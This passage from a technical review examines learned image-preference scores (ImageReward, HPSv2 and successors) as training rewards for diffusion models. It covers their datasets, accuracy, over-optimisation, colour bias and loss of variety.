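The released code subtracts 0.167 from the network's output and divides by 1.033. Xu and colleagues describe the resulting scores as roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so most pictures should score between −2 and 2. The division slightly changes the earlier example, because a gap of 1.0 between two published scores is a gap of 1.033 before standardisation, which gives a predicted preference of about 74 per cent. In the code's sample output, four pictures for one prompt score 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. The predicted preference for the first picture is 58 per cent against the second and 94 per cent against the last.

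Averages for whole models cover a narrower range. On user prompts, six generators from 2022 and 2023 averaged between −1.24 and 0.26, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.13. Their order matched the researchers' manual ranking of pictures from the same models. But on plain captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs, DALL-E 2 rose from third place to first, and Openjourney fell from first to third.

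Some later papers get ImageReward's scale wrong. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores as normalised to between 0 and 1, although its results include an average of 1.20. A training program that clipped the reward to that range would treat all pictures scoring below 0 as equally bad and all those scoring above 1 as equally good. If the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have an average of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 1, about 45 per cent of its pictures score below 0 and another 19 per cent above 1.

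### ReFL step by step

Xu and colleagues ruled out policy gradient because a diffusion model provides no likelihood for a finished picture, the obstacle that DDPO gets around. Reward feedback learning, or ReFL, uses the derivative of ImageReward instead. With 40 denoising steps, it works as follows:

1. Take captioned images from the pretraining data, compute the ordinary denoising loss and update the weights.
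2. Take a prompt, start from random noise, and pick a random stopping point with between 1 and 10 steps left.
3. Run the denoising steps up to that point without keeping the information needed for derivatives.
4. Have the network estimate the noise that remains, and remove all of it in one jump.
5. Decode the result into pixels, compute its ImageReward, and carry the derivative back through the scorer, the decoder and that single jump to the network's weights.

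In the notation of Clark and colleagues, the jump in the fourth step is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimated noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of picture and noise in the current array, with $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$. The formula explains why ReFL uses late steps. Any error in the noise estimate ends up in the predicted picture multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. Early on, when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, that factor is about 10. Late in the process, when $\alpha_t$ is 0.95, it is about a third.

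Xu and colleagues saw the effect when they made a one-step prediction at each of the 40 steps and scored it with ImageReward. All the predictions scored low for the first 15 steps. Some of the better pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores didn't reliably separate the pictures that would turn out well from the rest until after step 30.

ReFL chooses its stopping point at random because training through the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. But Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-1, which is the same algorithm as ReFL restricted to the last step, worked about as well as ReFL, so the instability probably isn't a general property of last-step training. They trained only LoRA weights, which may have kept the updates under control.

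The reward part of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\phi\big(r(c,\hat x_0)\big)\big]$$

with $\lambda=0.001$. The function $\phi$ converts the reward into a loss. Xu and colleagues give it as a ReLU, leaving out the change of sign that must make a higher reward count as a lower loss. The small $\lambda$ and the pretraining loss both serve to prevent rapid overfitting. The pretraining loss does a similar job to a KL penalty, but it ties the model to a set of real images and not to its own earlier behaviour.

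Half of every ReFL batch consisted of images from a 625,000-image subset of LAION-5B selected by aesthetic score. LAION's subset of images scoring 6.5 and above is the same size. This complicates the results, because ReFL partly trained the model on pictures that the LAION aesthetic score favours.

### What people thought of the results

Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and with three other methods that used ImageReward less directly. Dataset filtering trains on the highest-scoring generated pictures, and also on the lowest-scoring ones with "Weird image." added to their prompts. Reward weighting multiplies each picture's loss by its score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In each round, RAFT generates 100,000 pictures and trains on the 10,000 highest-scoring ones. People then ranked the outputs for each prompt. The table gives each method's win rate against the original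 model.

| Method | 466 user prompts | 90 difficult benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

ReFL came first on both sets of prompts, but its lead over dataset filtering was small. On user prompts, people preferred ReFL's picture to the filtering method's only 52 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how much of ReFL's advantage over the original model came from ImageReward, because the paper doesn't include a control model trained only on the 625,000 attractive images.

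RAFT, unlike ReFL, made the model worse. Each round trained the model on the pictures that ImageReward scored highest, and after three rounds people preferred the original model about four times out of five. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The model may have over-optimised ImageReward, but repeated training on a model's own output can also damage it whatever the reward. Rising ImageReward scores over the three rounds would suggest over-optimisation, and falling scores would suggest damage from repeated training, but the paper doesn't report them.

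A further experiment compared training with simple selection, in which the original model makes 64 pictures for a prompt and ImageReward picks one. On user prompts:

| | Average ImageReward | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.11 | – |
| After ReFL training | 0.61 | 58.4% |
| Best of 64 pictures | 1.34 | 73.3% |

Selection beat training by a wide margin, though it takes 64 times as much computation to generate each picture. The results also allow a rough check of the score against people's preferences. A gap of 0.50 predicts that people will prefer the ReFL pictures about 63 per cent of the time, and a gap of 1.23 predicts about 78 per cent for the selected ones. The actual figures were four to five percentage points lower. This shortfall could occur without over-optimisation, because gaps vary from prompt to prompt, which pulls the average expected preference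 toward 50 per cent.

### The four-prompt cross-check

Black and colleagues also trained a model on ImageReward and used the LAION aesthetic score as a held-out score. The purpose was to compare DDPO with DPOK, which uses a KL penalty. They trained a single LoRA model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the four prompts from the DPOK paper:

- "a green colored rabbit"
- "four wolves in the park"
- "a dog and a cat"
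- "a dog on the moon"

DDPO, run without a KL penalty, did better than the published DPOK results on every prompt. But for "four wolves in the park", the LAION score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues call this significant over-optimisation, though not severe or unreasonably fast, and their sample pictures after 20,000 queries still looked good.

The drop in the held-out LAION score shows that training on ImageReward can lower another learned score even on an ordinary prompt. But the pictures may not have become worse for someone who wanted four wolves, because the LAION score doesn't take the prompt into account. Four small wolves spread across a park might score lower than a dramatic portrait of one wolf, so the score could have fallen because the model was following the prompt better. Counting the wolves in each picture would have shown whether it was.

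For the same reason, the other three prompts aren't clear successes. A dog and a cat that merged into one attractive animal could keep a high LAION score. The scorer itself may also have been faulty, since the aesthetic results in the same paper came from a faulty version of it, and Black and colleagues don't specify which version they used here.

The speed of the drop doesn't carry over to larger experiments either. With four prompts, 25,000 queries amount to about 6,250 pictures per prompt, whereas the 50,000 queries on 398 animals in the file-size experiments came to about 126.

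### Weaknesses as a training target

ImageReward's labels may favour the wrong picture when a prompt specifies a number of objects. Under the annotation guidelines, three well-drawn wolves should usually rank above four wolves if one of the four has a deformed head. The guidelines also called for more leniency about errors that came from repetition, such as a second body attached to the first. If the network has learned the annotators' rule, a generator trained on ImageReward for "four wolves" can earn a higher reward by drawing fewer wolves well.

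ImageReward loses fine detail because it shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. This leaves 19 per cent of the pixels of a 512 by 512 picture and less than 5 per cent of a 1,024 by 1,024 one. A finger 10 pixels wide in the larger picture becomes about 2 pixels wide. Annotators reported malformed bodies in about 21 per cent of pictures, more than any other defect. The network probably can't detect many of the smaller malformations at that resolution, so training with ImageReward would do little to correct them.

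The labels are probably less reliable on style than on general appeal. Many prompts name Western artists, and the annotators worked with machine translations into Chinese. The guidelines suggested looking up unfamiliar names online, but also allowed annotators to judge the picture as a whole without understanding every word. A picture in an attractive but wrong style could therefore rank high. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and recommend training several and limiting reliance on any one.

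ImageReward also can't detect diversity collapse, because it scores one picture at a time. Fan and colleagues' results illustrate this. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with several methods to increase the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, and used ImageReward and HPSv2 as held-out scores. They measured diversity as the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of pictures made for the same prompt. Their own method, AC-Flow, trains an extra network to estimate the final reward from half-finished pictures.

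| Model | ImageReward | HPSv2 (× 100) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 before training | 0.13 | 27.67 | 4.77 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.85 | 28.21 | 4.37 |
| RAFT | 0.79 | 26.87 | 2.14 |
| ReFT, a similar filtering method | 0.92 | 27.23 | 2.24 |
| AC-Flow | 1.20 | 30.59 | 2.77 |

Diffusion-DPO and RAFT ended up with almost the same ImageReward, even though Diffusion-DPO kept most of the original variety and RAFT lost more than half of it.

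The two preference scores also conflict in the table. RAFT and ReFT raised ImageReward by 0.66 and 0.79, which are large gains on its scale, while HPSv2 fell slightly. The fall could be noise, since the original model's average HPSv2 score has a standard error of 0.88, but there is no sign of a matching gain. Fan and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the pictures, so we don't know which score better matched what people would have preferred.

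## Human Preference Score v2

Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) takes the same input as ImageReward, a picture and its prompt, and was also trained on people's rankings. It uses a simpler network than ImageReward and was trained on about six times as many comparisons. Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) built it mainly to rank image generators in a public benchmark, but other researchers soon used it as a training reward.

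### The prompts and pictures

The dataset, HPD v2, has 107,515 training prompts. Of these, 28,172 came from captions of photographs in the COCO collection, and the other 79,343 came from DiffusionDB, the collection of user prompts that ImageReward also used.

DiffusionDB prompts tend to be a short description followed by a string of style words. About 15 per cent name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5 per cent mention the art website ArtStation. Wu and colleagues objected that a generator trained without ArtStation pictures can't respond to that word, and that the style words often contradict each other. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts, telling it to remove anything unrelated to the main content, such as resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, authors and online platforms, and to describe the rest in one sentence.

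The rewriting sometimes removed more than that. One prompt included both the actor Robert Redford and the Star Wars character Jacen Solo, and only the character remained in the cleaned version. Another described the goddess Isis both as a Renaissance oil painting and as hyperrealism, and was rewritten as a sentence about "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis", with no medium specified. An annotator given such a prompt has no reason to mark down a photograph, even if the user wanted a painting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have introduced a bias, but they found no sign of one.

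The training pictures came from four generators (DALL·E 2, CogView2, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0) and included real photographs from COCO. The test set adds five older or weaker generators to check whether a score works on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 107,515 | 400 |
| Pictures per prompt | 4 | 9, plus a real photograph for the 100 COCO prompts |
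| Pictures in total | 430,060 | 3,700 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Choices between two pictures | 645,090 | 153,000 |

The dataset contains 433,760 pictures and 798,090 choices. Other numbers circulate because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives 433,760 as the number of pairs, not pictures, and the datasheet gives 789,090 choices, with two digits swapped. The arithmetic supports 798,090, since each ranking of four pictures yields six pairs, and 107,515 rankings yield 645,090. As with ImageReward, there are far fewer independent judgements than choices.

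The two pictures in an HPSv2 training pair always come from different sources. A policy gradient method such as GRPO compares pictures that one model made for the same prompt. HPSv2 was therefore never trained on human choices between two pictures from the same model, which are the choices it has to predict as a reward in such a run.

### The annotators and their instructions

Fifty labellers and seven quality checkers worked on the dataset between March and June 2023. Applicants first ranked 300 groups of pictures as a test, and 61 per cent of applicants were hired. A table in the paper lists the annotators as experts, but the text describes them as average people with no special training in art.

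Annotators were told to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". If one image was more attractive and better made, or the other was badly distorted or blurred, they were to rank the first higher even if the second fit the prompt more closely. If the two were about equally appealing, they were to reread the prompt and favor the image that matched it better.

One worked example has the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". The first picture shows a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns. The second is blurred and has structural faults. The guidelines rank the first picture higher.

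ImageReward's annotators followed a similar order of priorities. In both datasets, annotators often used the prompt only to choose between pictures of similar quality, so a generator can raise its score by making more attractive pictures without following the prompt any better. The annotators also read machine translations of the prompts, and their guidelines included a warning that names might be mistranslated.

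### From CLIP to a preference score

The CLIP model behind HPSv2 is ViT-H/14, which is larger than the one inside the LAION aesthetic score. Its image encoder turns the picture into a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers, and its text encoder turns the prompt into a vector $t$ of the same size. Both have length 1, so their product $t\cdot z$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The predicted probability that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 is a softmax over the two cosines:

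$$\hat y_1=\frac{\exp(t\cdot z_1/\tau)}{\exp(t\cdot z_1/\tau)+\exp(t\cdot z_2/\tau)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{t\cdot z_1-t\cdot z_2}{\tau}\right)$$

CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ during training. The smaller it is, the more a small gap between cosines affects the predicted preference. The paper doesn't give its value, but defines the published score as $100\,t\cdot z$, which equals the exponent in the formula if $\tau$ is 0.01, the usual value for CLIP models. The calculations below assume that value. If two cosines differ by 0.01, the formula then predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer the higher-scoring picture.

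Training makes the annotators' choices more probable. The loss is the same as ImageReward's, except that the cosine replaces the output of a scoring head. Wu and colleagues updated the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. They made 4,000 updates on 128 comparisons each, which is less than one pass through the data. Like ImageReward, the network receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, so fine detail is lost.

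In this formula, $t$ is constant for a fixed prompt, so HPSv2 is a linear function of the picture's embedding, just as the LAION aesthetic score is. A generator trained on HPSv2 therefore also gets the highest average score for a prompt by producing near-identical pictures.

Unlike the aesthetic score, HPSv2 has a different target for each prompt. But the targets have something in common. Write the embedding of prompt $p$ as the average over all prompts, $\bar t$, plus whatever is particular to that prompt, $d_p$:

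$$t_p\cdot z=\bar t\cdot z+d_p\cdot z$$

The first term is prompt-blind. A look that increases it raises the score for every prompt at once, whatever the picture shows.

### How accurate the score was

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicted correctly in the paper's tests.

| Predictor | ImageReward's test set | HPD v2 test set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 without further training | 57.1 | 65.1 |
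| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| First version of HPS | 61.2 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| One person predicting another | 65.3 | 78.1 |
| One person predicting the average | 53.9 | 85.0 |

Wu and colleagues point out that HPSv2 beats one person predicting another, 83.3 to 78.1, because it learned from many people and can approximate their average taste. The comparison with 85.0 is probably the fairer one. The paper also breaks the accuracy down by pairs of generators, and those figures move in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, as they would if each of the 400 prompts had a single verdict. That verdict must be the average of the ten annotators. On this reading, HPSv2 predicts the average slightly less well than one ordinary person does. (The 53.9 in the other column is hard to explain, since an average should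 be easier to predict than an individual.)

They also tuned the training settings on the test set, which inflates the 83.3. The effect is probably small, since learning rates across a wide range around the chosen one gave between 82.9 and 83.3.

The LAION aesthetic score ignores the prompt, yet it predicted 76.8 per cent of the choices, more than ImageReward and almost as many as one annotator predicted of another's, so the choices in this test set can largely be predicted from the images alone. An experiment with frozen layers supports this. Accuracy fell by just 0.4 points when Wu and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained only the image encoder, but by 4.9 points when they froze the image encoder instead. Most of what HPSv2 learned about preferences is therefore in its image encoder, and the term $\bar t\cdot z$, which does not depend on the prompt, may account for much of it.

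Accuracy also depends heavily on which generators made the two pictures. HPSv2 was right in 98.8 per cent of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but in only 72.0 per cent of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. It did little better than guessing, at 51.5 per cent, between two of the older systems, VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream.

HPSv2's 65.7 per cent accuracy on ImageReward's test set is a better guide for reward training than the 83.3 per cent, because all the pictures in that set came from Stable Diffusion. The figure is low partly because people disagree more about such pictures. HPSv2 predicted a person's choice at least as well as another person did.

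### Two versions and three ways of writing the score

A later version of the network, HPSv2.1, has a different scale. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695 on the benchmark prompts under HPSv2, while Xue and colleagues report 0.239 for it on the official prompts under v2.1. Reaching 0.30 is therefore a larger improvement for this model under v2.1 than under v2.

The version can be easy to miss because some papers write "HPS" for v2.1 after defining the abbreviation once. Some papers multiply the score by 100, as the original paper does, so 0.2695 becomes 26.95. Others rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and those scores can't be converted back unless the paper gives the limits used.

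### Training Stable Diffusion on HPSv2

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT on the training prompts from HPD v2. The main runs used 10,000 updates of 16 images each and took about eight hours on 16 Google TPU chips. They scored the results on the benchmark's four kinds of prompt: animation, concept art, paintings and photographs.

| Model | Average HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.2355 |
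| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.2717 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best model without reward training | 0.2786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after training on PickScore, DRaFT-LV | 0.2870 |
| After training on HPSv2, through all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| After training on HPSv2 with prompts from another collection, DRaFT-LV | 0.3349 |
| After training on HPSv2, ReFL | 0.3427 |
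| After training on HPSv2, DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

The gain of 0.084 is about twice the gap between GLIDE and the best model without reward training. Most of the gain remains when the prompts change, so the model did not just memorise good images for the training prompts.

The gain in HPSv2 is much smaller when the generator is trained on a different reward, PickScore. PickScore uses the same kind of CLIP network as HPSv2 but was trained on choices that users of a web app made between pictures. Training on PickScore raised HPSv2 by only about 0.018, a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. If the two scores measured the same thing, training on either should raise both by similar amounts. The other four fifths of the gain may include real preferences that PickScore misses, but it may also come from quirks of HPSv2.

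Clark and colleagues compared models trained on different rewards with the same animal prompts and found that HPSv2 generally made pictures more colourful and less photographic. The benchmark results fit this finding, as scores rose by 0.075 for photograph prompts, the smallest gain of the four kinds, and by 0.089 for paintings.

A model trained on only 45 animal names also applied its new style to other subjects, as expected if training had mostly increased the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

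In a longer run, Clark and colleagues combined HPSv2 with PickScore and a little of the aesthetic score. The trained model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time, so training on preference scores can improve the match with the prompt. However, the trained model also produced richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

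### What the gain would mean if taken literally

The softmax formula converts a gap in score into a predicted preference. For DRaFT-LV and the original model, the gap is $0.3536-0.2695=0.0841$. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8.41}}\approx0.9998$$

On this reading, people would choose the trained model's picture about 4,500 times for each time they chose the original's. Even with the smaller gain from training on PickScore, they would choose the trained model's picture about 85 per cent of the time.

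The scale matches annotators' choices reasonably well within the range of the human data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE differ by 0.036, which predicts a preference of 97 per cent. Two annotators who each had a 97 per cent chance of choosing the same picture would agree 95 per cent of the time. Annotators actually agreed 93.1 per cent of the time on this pair, the highest rate for any two generators in the test set.

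A gap of 0.084 is far outside that range. The nine generators whose pictures the annotators compared average between 0.236 and 0.272, and the trained model scores above the range of these averages by more than twice the range's width. Individual pictures vary more than averages do, but sample pictures in the HPSv2 paper from the strongest community models of the time score only about 0.29 to 0.31. The annotators for HPD v2 never compared pictures from a model trained on the score, so the probability that the formula returns for such pictures is not based on human choices between them.

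A second problem would partly remain even with more data at the high end. The generators in the benchmark were not trained to raise their HPSv2 scores, so the network scored some of their pictures too high and others too low. Reward training moves the model toward the kinds of picture the network overrates, so errors in the model's favour accumulate.

### FLUX and other newer generators

By 2025 researchers were using HPSv2.1 to train much stronger generators. Xue and colleagues applied their DanceGRPO method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, with HPSv2.1 as the only reward. They also measured CLIP similarity, PickScore and GenEval, none of which was used in training. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the objects its prompt names, in the right numbers, colours and positions.

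| Model | HPSv2.1 | CLIP similarity | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| After training | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| After training | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |

The weaker model improved on every measure, including following prompts. FLUX got worse at following prompts, although its reward rose. This may be because the human data is old. The annotators compared pictures from generators about as good as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their choices may still help improve a model of that quality, but they contain little information about what separates a good FLUX picture from a very good one. HPSv3, a successor, includes pictures from more advanced generators.

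The HPSv2 score also depended on the training method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xue and colleagues reached nearly the same score with DanceGRPO, a policy gradient method (0.365), and ReFL, a reward backpropagation method (0.357). They reached lower scores with DDPO (0.297) and an online version of DPO (0.241).

FLUX's pictures became brighter and more detailed as training went on. Xue and colleagues describe the pictures it made after training on HPSv2.1 alone as unnatural and "oily", and note that different seeds tended to give similar images. In their human evaluation on 240 prompts, artists consistently preferred FLUX after reward training. But the paper doesn't specify whether this version was trained on HPSv2.1 alone or also on CLIP similarity, so it's unclear whether the artists liked the oily pictures.

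Xue and colleagues also tried a cruder reward, which is 1 if a picture scores above 0.28 and 0 otherwise, and Stable Diffusion learned from it too. Going from 0.29 to 0.37 earns no extra reward, which would remove the incentive to raise scores into the range without human data. However, the published result is a training curve, which doesn't show whether the pictures were better.

*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on FLUX. DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1 from 0.305 to 0.353, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.388 to 0.375. ImageReward rose from 1.04 to 1.23, but UnifiedReward, a newer reward model built on a vision-language model, fell from 3.62 to 3.55. The paper attributes the problem to biases in HPSv2.1's training set.

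### What people thought

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 with several methods, then had ten trained annotators and three experts judge the pictures. Five annotators rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail. The last three columns give the percentage of excellent ratings.

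| Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The paper introduces Direct-Align and SRPO. All four methods that raised the HPSv2.1 score lowered the share of pictures people rated excellent overall. SRPO did not change the HPSv2.1 score but raised that share more than fivefold.

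SRPO scores each picture twice with HPSv2.1, once with a phrase for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with a phrase for an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general bias towards strong colour, cancels out. HPSv2.1 evidently contains information that can improve FLUX, but training on the plain score isn't a good way to use it.

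There is reason to be cautious about the size of SRPO's lead. Shen and colleagues designed the method to improve realism and texture detail, and realism and detail were two of the four qualities their annotators rated. Shen and colleagues also implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves, and the original developers might have tuned those methods better. The declines for the other methods are small. With 500 prompts, a rate near 5 per cent can have a standard error of about one percentage point, so DRaFT-LV's drop from 5.3 to 4.7 could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that all four methods improved the reward but none improved the overall rating.

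Gains in HPSv2.1 also mean little when compared across papers, as this table and that of Xue and colleagues show. DanceGRPO lowered FLUX's GenEval score by almost the same amount in both experiments, 0.098 and 0.093, which suggests that it changed the model to a similar extent. Yet the reward rose by 0.068 in one and by 0.008 in the other. FLUX's HPSv2.1 score before training also differed, at 0.304 and 0.289, so the two groups must have generated or scored their test pictures differently.

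Shen and colleagues add that models trained on HPSv2 drift toward reddish tones. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists oversaturated colour as a bias of the HPS family. This is only weak support, because the paper's human evaluations tested other rewards. But it agrees with what Clark and colleagues saw two years earlier on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much weaker generator, using a different training method. The preference for strong colour therefore probably comes from the reward rather than any one training algorithm.

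### Variety

Like ImageReward, HPSv2 can't detect diversity collapse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety two generators lost when trained on HPSv2 with GRPO. The table shows variety as the Vendi score, which Barceló and colleagues also used, and as recall, which is roughly the share of the original model's range that the trained model still covers.

| Generator | Training | Vendi score | Recall |
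|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 40.8 | 0.29 |
| | GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.1 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 33.8 | 0.07 |
| | GRPO with a KL penalty | 35.7 | 0.09 |

Both models lost about half their distinct kinds of picture, and the newer one kept only 7 per cent of its original range. The KL penalty, at the strength used, recovered little of what was lost. It did not lower the reward either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.60 with the penalty and 0.54 without it, on a scale that Liu and colleagues normalised from 0 to 1.

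## Where the learned scores fail alike and where they differ

The LAION aesthetic score, ImageReward and HPSv2 were trained on different people's judgements of different pictures, so the results in their own papers can't be compared directly. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy of all three on four test sets. Accuracy is the percentage of times a scorer correctly predicted which of two pictures for the same prompt people chose, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

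### Accuracy on four test sets

| Scorer | HPD v2 | HPD v3 | PickScore's test set | ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 without preference training | 65.1 | 48.6 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 76.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

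HPD v3 is the dataset behind HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2. It adds pictures from newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

The top two rows show how much each test set depends on the prompt. Plain CLIP mostly measures whether a picture matches its prompt, while the LAION score ignores the prompt. On HPD v2, where looks alone predict most of the choices, the LAION score beats plain CLIP by almost 12 points and also beats ImageReward. High accuracy on HPD v2 is therefore mainly evidence that a scorer can judge looks. On PickScore's test set, plain CLIP beats the LAION score by 4 points. The people choosing there were web app users who had generated the pictures themselves, so they knew what they had asked for. HPD v2's annotators worked from rewritten versions of other people's prompts and were instructed to put appeal first.

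All three scores do much worse on HPD v3. The LAION score falls to 59.9 per cent accuracy and ImageReward to 58.6 per cent, both not far above chance. HPSv2 drops by 18 points. Human disagreement probably isn't the main reason, because HPSv3 still ranks 76.9 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Ma and colleagues blame the narrow range of pictures that older scorers were trained on, most of which came from Stable Diffusion and similar models. But HPD v3 also differs from HPD v2 in that it includes 57,759 photographs from the internet, and pairs based on choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. Ma and colleagues kept only the photographs that ranked in the top 10 per cent of their category according to an aesthetic predictor, apparently the LAION one. If people tended to prefer these photographs to generated pictures, the LAION score would get those pairs right partly because it had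 been used to choose the photographs.

A further experiment in the same paper suggests that old data is not the main problem. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-H/14, the network inside HPSv2, on the same newer data and under the same conditions as HPSv3. It reached only 63.5 per cent on HPD v3, slightly less than HPSv2. HPSv3 uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and a 2-billion-parameter version reached 66.3 per cent. The training settings may have suited the largest network best, but the CLIP result still weakens the idea that HPSv2 struggles with FLUX mainly because its human data is old.

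The scores look better when they rank whole generators. Ma and colleagues compared each score's ranking of 11 generators with people's ranking, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The LAION score reached 0.76, ImageReward 0.77 and HPSv2 0.87. Averaging over many prompts explains much of the improvement. If a scorer picks the better generator's picture 65 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the better generator would win about 650 of 1,000 comparisons, give or take 15, so the scorer would almost never rank the two generators wrongly.

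Averaging cancels only random errors, however. If a scorer overrates strong colour, the error is in the same direction in every comparison, and training on that score accumulates it. A score can therefore be good enough to rank generators on a leaderboard and still be a bad training target.

### Pictures unlike the training data

A simple model shows why accuracy matters more once a score becomes a target. Suppose a picture's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and both follow bell curves. Among pictures with a given score, the average quality is above the overall average by

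$$\mathbb E[q\mid s]-\bar q=\rho^2\,(s-\bar s),\qquad \rho^2=\frac{\operatorname{var}(q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. The rest of the excess score is error. Under the same assumptions, the scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so an accuracy can be turned into a value of $\rho^2$. HPSv2's 83.3 per cent on HPD v2 gives 0.75, and its 65.3 per cent on HPD v3 gives 0.21. On the first set, three quarters of a high-scoring picture's excess would be real quality. On the second, only about a fifth would be.

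These shares are rough and probably too low, because human choices contain mistakes too. But the calculation assumes that the errors stay the same size however high the score goes, and there is little reason to expect that in reward training. DRaFT, for instance, pushed Stable Diffusion 1.4's average HPSv2 score far beyond the range of the pictures people had compared.

*HPSv3++* (2026), which describes a modified version of HPSv3, tries to measure the problem by computing the standard deviation of HPSv3 scores within groups of pictures made for the same prompt. The average is 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures were in the scorer's training data, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, a newer generator whose pictures were not. The standard deviation also shrinks while a generator trains on HPSv3, from 1.07 to 0.82 in one example.

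The paper interprets a small spread in scores as a sign that the scorer can no longer distinguish better pictures from worse ones. That may be right, but a good generator might also produce pictures of more even quality, and a generator losing its variety would produce pictures with more similar scores. Asking people to rank the same groups early and late in training would separate these explanations. If the scorer's agreement with people fell along with the spread, the evidence for the paper's interpretation would be much stronger.

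### One style for every prompt

An image generator can learn to produce the style a reward model scores highly even when the prompt calls for a different one. Clark and colleagues call this over-generalisation. The clearest example is the model they trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score, which produced detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

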